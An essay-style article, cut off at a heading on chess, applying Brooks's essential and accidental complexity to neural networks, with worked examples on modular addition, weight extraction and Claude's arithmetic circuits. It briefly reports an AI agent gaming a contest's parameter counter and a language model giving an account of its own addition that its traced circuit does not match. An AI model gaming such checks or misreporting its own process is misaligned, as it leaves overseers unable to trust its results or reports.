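# Essential and accidental complexity in software learned from data

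## Brooks's distinction and what it means to learn a program

Essential complexity is the difficulty in software that comes from the problem itself and remains whatever tools or notation programmers use. Accidental complexity is the difficulty that comes from how people produce or represent the program. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks drew this distinction in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to explain why software had not become cheaper as fast as computers had, and programmers still argue over it. He had in mind programs that people write instruction by instruction. Many programs now in use were made differently. Their makers supplied examples, a measure of success and a rough structure, and a computer searched for the rest. The resulting neural networks recognise speech, forecast the weather, play chess and hold conversations, although nobody wrote down the rules by which they do it.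 It is an open question whether making software this way removes essential complexity or moves it to parts of the work that programmers are less used to examining. The answer affects how far anyone can check or correct such programs.

### Essence and accident

Brooks took his two terms from Aristotle. He describes the essence of a software entity as "a construct of interlocking concepts": data sets, relationships among data items, algorithms, and the calls that invoke functions. The construct is abstract, since it stays the same in any programming language, but it is also precise and detailed. The accidents are the work of expressing it in a language and fitting it to a machine. In a payroll program, the rule that overtime earns a higher rate is part of the essence, while releasing memory after each record is an accident. The word "accident" has misled readers, and Brooks (1995) explained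 in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* that he had meant something close to "incidental", not chance or mishap.

Brooks believed that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the conceptual construct. A specification describes what a program must do, separately from how it does it. He considered syntax errors "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors.

Brooks traced the difficulty to four properties of software: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Software is complex because its parts rarely repeat. A programmer who finds two parts alike merges them, so a larger program has more different parts, and the number of interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Software must also conform to tax rules, file formats and other systems that different people designed at different times, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the complexity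 they impose. It has to change because users apply successful software to tasks at the edge of its original purpose, and because it outlives the machines it was written for. Finally, software is invisible. A building has a floor plan, but an attempt to draw a program yields several overlaid graphs (the flow of control, the flow of data, the pattern of dependencies), which usually cannot be drawn on a plane without crossing lines.

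### The arithmetic of the limit

Brooks found that the advances that had helped programmers most had all cut accidental work. High-level languages, which free the programmer from dealing with the machine's registers and branches, had by most estimates raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing gave programmers their results at once, so they no longer forgot the details of their work while waiting for a batch of jobs to run. Unified environments such as Unix made it easy to use programs together. Each of these gains had a limit. For instance, nobody notices further improvement once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second.

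To see how much more such advances can give, let *a* be the accidental share of all the work on a program, and let a new tool do that share *s* times faster. The essential share, 1 − *a*, takes as long as before. The accidental share now takes *a*/*s*. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

If half the work is accidental (*a* = 0.5), a tool that doubles the speed of that half gives an overall speed-up of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A tool that makes it ten times faster gives 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and even an infinitely fast tool gives only 1/0.5 = 2. For a tenfold overall gain, the denominator has to fall to 0.1, so *a*(1 − 1/*s*) must equal 0.9. Since 1 − 1/*s* is less than 1 for any real tool, *a* must exceed 0.9. If the tool speeds up accidental work a hundredfold, *a* must be about 0.91, and if it speeds it up only tenfold, all the work must be accidental.

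Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Brooks wrote down only the sum behind it, in which a task's total time is the sum of each component's frequency multiplied by its time, and the remark about nine-tenths. The formula's result depends on the size of *a*. In 1986 he believed that conceptual work took most of the time. In the 1995 chapter he put the accidental part at "about half or less", called this an opinion, and added that measurement could in principle settle the matter.

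The ceiling applies only to better means of expression. Brooks thought that people could also reduce the essential work, and recommended buying software where possible, testing prototypes, growing systems by small additions and cultivating great designers. If a method makes the essential share *t* times faster, the gain becomes 1/((1 − *a*)/*t* + *a*/*s*), and the ceiling of 2 no longer applies. The claim that machine learning reduces essential complexity means that *t* is greater than 1.

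### Why Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence was one of the remedies Brooks considered and rejected, partly for reasons he took from David Parnas, a software engineer who had just resigned from a panel advising the United States government on computing for missile defence. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas distinguished two meanings of the term. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers. What counts as AI-1 changes over time. In the Middle Ages, people thought arithmetic required intelligence, but it is now regarded as mechanical. A speech recogniser that used Bayesian mathematics would be AI-1 but not AI-2.

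Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, but could not identify any techniques in it that researchers could carry from one problem to the next. He thought AI-2 was dangerous. Its practitioners added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules missed, and ended up with programs whose behaviour they understood poorly and could hardly predict. Critics now make much the same complaint about neural networks, but Parnas made it about rules that anyone could read one at a time.

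Brooks agreed with this critique. He saw little in common between the techniques of speech recognition and those of image recognition, and he had trouble seeing how either would change programming practice. He also argued more generally that the hard part of software is deciding what to say, so a better way of saying it can bring only marginal gains.

Brooks thought more highly of expert systems, which he regarded as the most advanced part of artificial intelligence. An expert system consists of an inference engine, a general program that draws conclusions, and a rule base, which holds what experts know about one field. He thought the most important advance was "the separation of the application complexity from the program itself". Engineers could perfect the engine once and reuse it, storing the particulars of each field separately in a uniform format. Supplying those particulars still required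 articulate experts who knew why they did things. Machine learning keeps the separation but relaxes the requirement that experts explain their reasoning. A general training procedure replaces the inference engine and examples replace the rules, so a radiologist who cannot explain how she recognises a fracture can still supply what she knows by labelling X-rays.

Automatic programming, the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, was the closest thing to a learned program among the remedies of 1986. Parnas thought the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people then had. Brooks allowed a few exceptions to this, such as generators of sorting programs and some systems for differential equations. In those fields, a few parameters characterised each problem, and engineers had a library of known solutions and explicit rules for choosing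 among them. He found it hard even to imagine how to extend the technique to ordinary software. Training a neural network requires no such library or rules.

### Finding a program by training

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results to another layer of the same kind. The final numbers represent a label, a move or a word. The designer chooses the order of these operations, called the architecture, and leaves the weights to be set by training. This requires training data, usually example inputs with the desired outputs, and an objective, which is a quantity that training reduces, such as prediction error, or increases, such as a reward.

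The search uses gradient descent. The computer starts from random weights, runs the network on some examples and calculates the objective. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the objective, and how steeply. These slopes make up the gradient, and the backpropagation algorithm computes them all in one backward pass through the calculation. The computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, then repeats the cycle from the new weights. In symbols, with weights *w*, objective *L* and step size η, each step replaces *w* by *w* − η∇*L*(*w*).

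An example with one weight shows how the parts work together. The architecture multiplies the input by *w*, the data is a single example with input 2 and output 6, and the objective is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². At a starting value of *w* = 1, the error is 16 and its slope, 4(2*w* − 6), is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the weight to 2.6 and reduces the error to 0.64. The second brings the weight to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. The finished program triples its input without a programmer having written the 3.

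People chose everything else. If the designer had picked "add *w* to the input" as the architecture, training on the same example would have found *w* = 4, again with no error. Given an input of 3, the first program returns 9 and the second returns 7, and the example alone doesn't show which is right. The designer decided that by choosing an architecture, perhaps without noticing that there was a decision to make. And if someone had typed 7 instead of 6 in the example, training the first program would have found *w* = 3.5, which fits the mistaken example exactly. Practitioners guard against such faults by testing the finished network on examples kept out of training, but the test is only as good as those examples.

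Andrej Karpathy (2017), in *Software 2.0*, described this procedure as a new kind of programming. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer specifies one point in the space of possible programs by writing each line of code. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, such as matching a dataset or winning at Go, chooses an architecture that defines a region of program space, and has a computer search that region. The dataset and the architecture make up the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. Architectures and training systems were becoming standardized, so most active development consisted of collecting, cleaning and labelling data. When a network fails on rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of changing the code.

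Most of the advantages Karpathy listed ease what Brooks called accidental difficulties. A network consists largely of matrix multiplications and thresholds, so engineers can easily move it between machines and design chips for it. Every pass takes the same time and memory, which rules out memory leaks and unintended infinite loops. A language model repeats the pass many times to write a long answer, so this constancy doesn't extend to the whole answer. A team that wants twice the speed can remove half of the network's channels, retrain it, and accept slightly worse results. Two of his claims come closer to the essential difficulties. He thought that for a large portion of real-world problems, collecting data is significantly easier than writing the program, and that in work with images, video, sound and speech, a network is better code than any that people could come up with.

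He also counted it a benefit that two networks trained separately can continue training together until they "meld into an optimal whole". A software engineer who follows Parnas would hesitate at this, because Parnas recommended dividing programs into modules small enough for people to analyse completely. Once two modules have adjusted to each other, nobody can alter one and count on the other to behave as before. This property is called entanglement, and it means that a change to one input, example or behaviour alters others that nobody meant to change.

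Karpathy acknowledged that large networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how. He predicted that developers in many fields will have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they do not. He also warned that networks can fail silently by adopting biases from training data too large for anyone to examine properly, and that adversarial examples, inputs crafted to deceive a network, produce errors no person would make. Opacity, the difficulty of telling from the weights what a network computes and why, closely resembles Brooks's invisibility, though a written program at least has parts that somebody named. Karpathy expected learned software to spread wherever people can evaluate a program repeatedly using few resources but find the algorithm hard to design.

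### Removed or moved

In *Reducing Essential Complexity*, a letter to the readers of a machine-learning newsletter, Ng (2019) argued that deep learning reduces the essential complexity of software. Computer vision programmers used to devise pipelines of many steps, including feature extractors and geometric transformations. Now they gather data and train a network. Ng argued that deep learning does more than make the old design easier to express, because it "has completely changed what we design". In Brooks's terms, programmers no longer have to design the interlocking concepts that made up the essence of the old program.

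Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes a broader argument. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built systems around their own knowledge of the subject, and methods that used far more computation for search or learning later outperformed those systems. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, as are space, objects and everything else in the outside world that minds deal with. He argued that researchers should therefore build in only methods that can "find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

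Brooks had used the same phrase, "arbitrary complexity", in 1986 for the complexity that human institutions force on programmers through their interfaces, and he saw it as a reason to expect no relief. Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from a wider class of arbitrary things, and the two differ in their standard of success. Sutton wrote that learning methods can find good approximations, while Brooks insisted in 1995 that each detail of a system must be specified exactly, "not just statistically". Both can be right about their own examples. A vision system that mistakes one photograph in a thousand may be excellent, but a payroll program that gets one tax code in a thousand wrong has a fault that someone must repair. Sutton's argument also concerns who deals with the complexity. It does not show that any of the complexity disappears, since he describes it as endless and says that the methods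 capture it.

The rival answer, that learning moves essential complexity, starts from the essential work that Ng said remains. In the same letter, he included choosing the problem and designing every step from acquiring data to deploying the model. Brooks had said that the hardest part of all was deciding precisely what to build. He held that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. A training set and an objective are a kind of specification, made up of examples and a way to score results. People have to decide which examples to include, who labels them, and which errors matter more. A blog post, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (2026), includes Karpathy's remark that, when directing AI agents, he felt he was becoming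 a bottleneck in "even knowing what are we trying to build".

Learning may still ease this part of the work. People can often judge examples of something they cannot define, which is why Brooks wanted clients to see prototypes. Someone who cannot state what makes a message spam can still label a thousand messages as spam or not spam, and each label conveys a little of the requirement. The labels do not specify how to treat kinds of messages that nobody thought to include.

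Choosing between the two answers requires tasks for which people have built both a written program and a learned one. Seven such tasks, ordered roughly from most to least exactly specifiable, are addition, chess, weather forecasting, the choice of advertisements, driving, general knowledge and the conduct of an assistant. In all of them, a reduction in code is weak evidence that complexity was removed. For example, the developers of the chess program Stockfish deleted its handwritten evaluation of positions, but that removed complexity only if comparable work did not appear elsewhere.

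### An objection to the distinction itself

Dan Luu (2020), in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, argues that nobody can tell essential complexity from accidental, which would make the comparison pointless. Putting a bound on the accidental share would require knowing about problems that no one attempts because present tools make them too laborious. Luu describes queries he ran at work over an enormous store of performance data. Doing even one year of an ordinary 1986 processor's work in five minutes would, by his estimate, have taken ten Cray-2 supercomputers, of which the manufacturer made perhaps 27. A programmer in 1986 would not have thought of such a query as a problem, so Brooks's estimate could not have included it. Luu finds it unbelievable that more than 1% of the complexity he met in this task was essential.

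History supports Luu on the forecasts. A decade after Brooks wrote, the 5,000 people working on Windows 2000 could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, because they lacked version control and testing tools that later became common. Luu also denies that there is a sharp line between essential and accidental complexity. Brooks held that buying a component addresses essential complexity, while better languages remove only accidental complexity. Yet a library for matching patterns in text may be a separate purchase in one language and built into another. David Harel made a related point in 1992 by imagining that Brooks's essay had appeared in 1952 with the same claims. Brooks replied that accidental difficulties had plainly dominated in the 1950s, that his essay said so at the start, and that separating the two kinds of difficulty was the whole point.

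Luu is right about some of this. The share *a* is not fixed. The formula holds for a given task and a given value of *a*, but it does not limit progress on tasks that people have yet to imagine. Neural networks also now handle both speech and images, so Brooks's remark about their separate techniques is no longer true. The body of transferable technique that Parnas found missing now exists, but Brooks's other reason, the difficulty of deciding what to say, does not depend on it. Luu also guessed that a much improved successor to the language model GPT-2 might help programmers significantly. That guess has held up well, but it concerns networks that write code for people, not networks that are themselves the program.

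A better answer than Brooks's to the complaint that no clear line separates essential from accidental complexity is to state the boundary of the task first. Luu spent time writing code to read log files whose format was irregular. If the format was fixed, reading it was part of the task, an instance of what Brooks calls conformity. If Luu was free to change the format, the same work was accidental. Luu cites the programmer Michael Feathers's remark that one person's essential complexity is another's accidental complexity, which is what one would expect if people draw the boundary in different places. Once the boundary is stated, moving from a written program to a learned one for the same task amounts to a change of tool, which essential complexity should survive. A difficulty that appears in both versions is plausibly essential, and one that appears in only one is probably accidental. This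 test can err, since both versions may share an accidental difficulty, such as a slow computer, but it doesn't require estimating percentages.

### Where complexity can sit, and how to measure it

In learned software there are five places to look. The network with one weight has something in each of them.

| Place | Contents | In the one-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Written code | Architecture, training procedure and the software around the network | "Multiply by *w*", and the rule for each step |
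| Training data | Examples and their labels | Input 2, output 6 |
| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Squared error |
| Weights | The numbers that training found | 3 |
| Checking | Tests before release and monitoring after it | Trying the input 3 and expecting 9 |

Learned software looks very simple if we examine only its code. How much complexity lies outside the code depends on what we measure. We can measure information, as the length of the shortest complete description. We can also count design decisions, the choices by a person that change what the finished program does, or estimate the effort a competent person needs to understand the program well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. These measures often give different results. For example, a table of postal charges contains a lot of information but is easy to understand, while an objective may fit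 on one line and reflect a design decision that changes everything the program does.

Information is the only one of these with an exact theory. Brooks wished in 1995 for a way to quantify the information content of static structures, as Claude Shannon's theory does for messages, and judged the task beyond him. Mathematicians had proposed one in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. It gives a bound on what training can produce. Let *C* be the code, including the architecture and the objective, *D* the data, and *r* the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its starting weights and other random choices. If training is deterministic, the same *C*, *D* and *r* always lead to the same weights *W*. One can therefore describe *W* by describing those three things and adding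 the instruction "run *C* on *D* with seed *r*, and print the weights". The instruction has a fixed length *c*, whatever the network, so

*K*(*W*) ≤ *K*(*C*, *D*, *r*) + *c*.

In practice, parallel hardware may finish operations in a varying order and round their results differently. The right-hand side then has to include a record of those variations.

A billion weights of two bytes each fill two gigabytes. But if a ten-line program generated all of the training examples, the shortest description of those weights is no longer than the training code, the ten lines and the seed, plus the constant. With data collected from the world, the bound is usually loose, because the data may be far larger than the weights and training discards most of it. In both cases, the optimiser adds no information beyond the constant. Any regularities the network has learned were already in what people supplied,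 or follow from it by calculation.

*K* does not measure understanding, because it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and adding an instruction to search every line of play to its end gives a complete description of a perfect player. Yet nobody knows what that player's first move would be. Similarly, someone who has a network's training code, data and seed may have no way to find out what the network does with a new input except to run it. *K* is also uncomputable in general. Compressing a program gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest description, but cannot show that no shorter one exists. Researchers disagree about whether weights are inherently opaque or only seem so because we lack better tools. Counting bits cannot settle this, because people who ask for an explanation want one in concepts they already have, however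 many bits it takes.

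## Addition: one line of code and a network that learns the same task

Addition is the easiest of the seven tasks to judge because everyone agrees on what an adding program must do, and a correct one is tiny. Anything more in a learned adder does not come from the problem. Researchers have looked most closely at modular addition, in which the count returns to zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 makes 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add with a modulus of 113 and then worked out from its weights how it did so.

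### Nine characters and 226,688 weights

In Python the written program is `(a+b)%113`, where the percent sign takes the remainder after division. Anyone who knows the notation can predict its output for any pair of numbers, and changing the modulus means editing one number.

The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models. It takes three symbols (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and turns each into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. Four parallel units, called attention heads, then copy information from the first two positions to the third, in proportions that depend on the symbols. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and a final matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

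| Part | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 113 numbers and the equals sign | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Markers for the three positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention, four matrices in each of four heads | 16 × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Connections into the neurons | 128 × 512 | 65,536 |
| Connections out of the neurons | 512 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Constants added before and after the neurons | 512 + 128 | 640 |
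| Scores for the answers | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) reports 211,456 weights for the same architecture with 54 symbols. The same sum gives exactly that number if the equals sign counts as a possible answer. Counting it that way here would add 128 to the total.

At four bytes a weight, the network takes up about 900 kilobytes, some 100,000 times the length of the written program. Even a plain list of answers would be smaller, since there are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network has nearly 18 weights for each pair.

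Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. Training takes little time, and *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports repeating all 40,000 passes through the data in 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor. After about 1,400 passes the network had memorised its training sums but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums came close to 100% only around pass 10,000, a delay that researchers call grokking. Without weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or some similar pressure, the network never got past memorising. A network that memorises and one that generalises both fit the training sums, so a person had to supply a preference between them, in this case for small weights, a choice that the written program doesn't require. More training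 data would also have helped, since networks given enough of the pairs improved on seen and unseen sums together.

### How the network adds

The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. The number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number. With *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, and with *k* = 14 they go round fourteen times. The trained network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embeddings hold the cosine and sine of each number's angle at these frequencies.

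Attention and the neurons then combine the two numbers according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The identities call for products, which attention can supply. The proportion in which a head copies from each position is itself a wave in *a* and *b*, and it multiplies the embeddings, which are waves too. Finally, for every candidate answer *c*, the output matrix calculates

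cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

and adds the results for the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, which is to say when *c* is the right answer.

Take 100 + 50. The sum is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies 1,400/113 turns round the circle, which after dropping whole turns is 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°. The number 50 lies at 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give

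cosine: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sine: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

This point is at 66/113 of a turn. The candidate 37 is at the same point, because 14 × 37 = 518 = 4 × 113 + 66, so it scores 1. The candidate 45 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network needs several frequencies because one barely separates the right answer from a wrong one. With equal weight on all five frequencies, the scores are as follows.

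| Candidate | *k* = 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The trained network gives the five frequencies somewhat unequal weights, but the principle is the same. The network and `(a+b)%113` share only the modulus and the return to zero, which are plausibly essential. The circles, frequencies and cosines appear only in the network and are accidental.

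### Testing the explanation

Waves in the weights might be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested their interpretation by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. The intact network's error on unseen sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas giving every answer the same probability produces an error of ln 113, or about 4.7. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error considerably, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the error by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Keeping only the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the sines and cosines halved the error. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability.

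This is strong evidence, because an explanation that left out something important should perform worse than the network it explains, and this one performs better. It also shows that people can understand an opaque network, at least one of this size. But the paper reports that "significant amounts of manual effort" went into explaining a program that a computer can produce in minutes.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random seeds, used the same method with only three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The choice of frequencies depends on the random seed and is accidental in Brooks's sense.

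### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the method can differ between networks trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team named the Clock, while others used a method called the Pizza that nobody had described before.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. On the clock, 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 therefore has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, and each other sum has a different line. The network finds the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint.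 This fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. Using several circles with different spacing fixes most of these failures. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and six gave 100%.

Small design choices determined which method a network learned. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting that controls the mix of normal attention and a fixed, uniform kind. Networks with little normal attention learned the Pizza and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a sharp boundary that moved as the networks grew wider. Many networks learned neither method. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged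 the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

All these networks learned the same problem and answered correctly. Someone who set the width of the layers was also choosing an algorithm, probably without knowing it, and no test of the answers would have revealed which one. Brooks listed algorithms among the things that make up a program's essence. Modular addition suggests that he was describing the essence of a particular piece of software rather than of the problem, since the Clock, the Pizza and the remainder operator all solve it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm lies behind these networks. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza differ less than they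 appear to. But an algorithm common to all trained networks could come from the way people build and train them, and the written program doesn't use it.

### Turning weights back into code

Since a short program exists for the task, software might be able to recover one from the network's weights. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system called MIPS to do this. They trained recurrent networks on 62 small tasks with numbers. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from each item to the next. For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that makes no errors on the test, simplifies its weights without changing what it computes, and groups its internal states into clusters. It then labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how one state leads to the next, and searches for the shortest formulas that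 reproduce the table.

This worked very well for the addition of two binary numbers. The network's internal states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS produced a short Python loop in which the carry becomes 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. This is the ripple-carry adder, the binary form of the method children learn at school. The researchers then used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that the loop adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have established.

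MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks and failed on 30. The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks did not learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures a network had learned the task but MIPS could not turn it into code. MIPS extracted a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. A programmer can move from modulo 3 to modulo 4 by changing one digit, so the additional difficulty must lie in how the networks represented the task. Michaud and colleagues attribute MIPS's failures in general to noise, which puts a few wrong entries into the table, and to networks that store information in continuous quantities instead of distinct states.

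Two programs generated from the same network show how much clutter a network's weights can contain. The network adds the last five numbers in a list. The program generated with the simplifying steps stores five numbers and adds them up. The one generated without those steps does the same job with constants such as 198, 472 and 483, which have nothing to do with the task.

We can also estimate the clutter by asking how few weights an adder needs. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The first two entries, which coding agents trained from data, had 6,080 and 1,644 weights. The contest has a separate category for networks with weights worked out by hand. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a network with five weights, which got all 10,010 test sums right.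 Ordinary training evidently leaves a lot that the task doesn't need. But the five weights are enough only because the agent's architecture already contains a suitable wave pattern and a mechanism for carrying digits, so part of the program moved from the weights into the code. In its next session the agent gamed the parameter counter, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a simple adder.

Knowledge of the algorithm can also enter a network through its training data. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) trains transformers of about 205,000 weights to add binary numbers of 8 to 12 bits. To obtain strong networks, it trains them to predict the carry in each column as well as the sum, and preparing those targets requires already knowing how to add.

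### Addition inside a language model

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, completes "36+59=". Each neuron in such a model takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features contributed to an answer and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

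They found that two routes to the answer run in parallel. In the approximate route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds only the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", in effect an entry in a memorised addition table, activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

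When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The circuit they had traced contained no such procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. A comment in written code can also be wrong, but a reader can check it against the code. Checking the model's explanation required a specially built tool, which the researchers estimate gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also warn that their examples are selected successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

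The same table entry was also active in text that has little to do with arithmetic exercises. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959, the year before the journal's founding, plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Programmers share components too, but they can search the code for everything that calls a function. Someone who adjusted this feature to fix an arithmetic mistake would have no list of its other uses and might unintentionally change dates in citations, which is a case of entanglement inside a single network.

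Research on other models supports parts of this account. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle drawn out into a spiral, and proposed that they add using a version of the Clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models work digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one symbol. It also cites work in which slow waves represent the approximate size of the answer and fast waves handle the remainders, much as Claude computes the two separately.

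Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the Clock-like findings with the view that correct answers come from a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each cover some cases. The disagreement matters most for numbers longer than those in training, where the method taught in schools still works but a collection of partial rules may not. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after further training on arithmetic. The last digits of both inputs were easy to read from its internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. A variant of the training improved the representation, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. For that model, at least, the heuristic view fits better, because the model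 had orderly representations of numbers but lacked the essential part of addition, the rule that makes it the same task at every length.

### What a toy task can show

A comparison on addition favours the written program from the start, because people normally train networks for tasks such as recognising speech, where no one can write a good program. Ng's claim that learning reduces essential complexity is about those tasks. A speech recogniser's weights must hold a great many facts about sounds and accents, which any program for the job would need in some form, and there is no nine-character program to compare it with. The addition example therefore doesn't show that all but a hundred-thousandth of a speech recogniser is accidental complexity.

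The results still bear on larger systems, because much of the small networks' complexity came from random starting weights, spare capacity and the choice of layer widths, which are present whenever someone trains a network. The addition networks show that these factors can add complexity the problem doesn't require, and that perfect test results don't always determine which method a network uses. How much complexity these factors add elsewhere is an open question. Larger models may even vary less than the small ones. *Close enough?* cites Štefánik and others, who found that different families of language models represent numbers with similar waves.

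The success in reading the weights is harder to extend. Nanda and colleagues could recognise trigonometric identities because the mathematics of modular addition is well understood, and they could check every output against a known answer. Networks trained with most of their weights at zero have smaller circuits, but a researcher still has to recognise what a circuit computes, and most useful tasks have no known program to compare it with.

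The addition task also leaves out the work that Brooks considered hardest, which is deciding what to build. `(a+b)%113` is both a complete specification and a program. It can label all 12,769 examples correctly, so nobody had to settle a disputed case or decide which mistakes would matter most.

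## Chess: replacing a handwritten evaluation with a network

The rules of chess fill a few pages and define exactly who has won, so a chess program has as exact a goal as an adding program. But nobody knows a short program that plays chess well without an enormous amount of calculation, and for decades programmers compensated by writing what strong players knew into their programs. Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop in public, allows an unusually direct comparison between handwritten and learned evaluation, because most of the surrounding program stayed in place when the evaluation changed. Its developers wrote an evaluation of chess positions by hand, added a neural network beside it in August 2020, and deleted the handwritten version in 2023.

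### A score made of chess concepts

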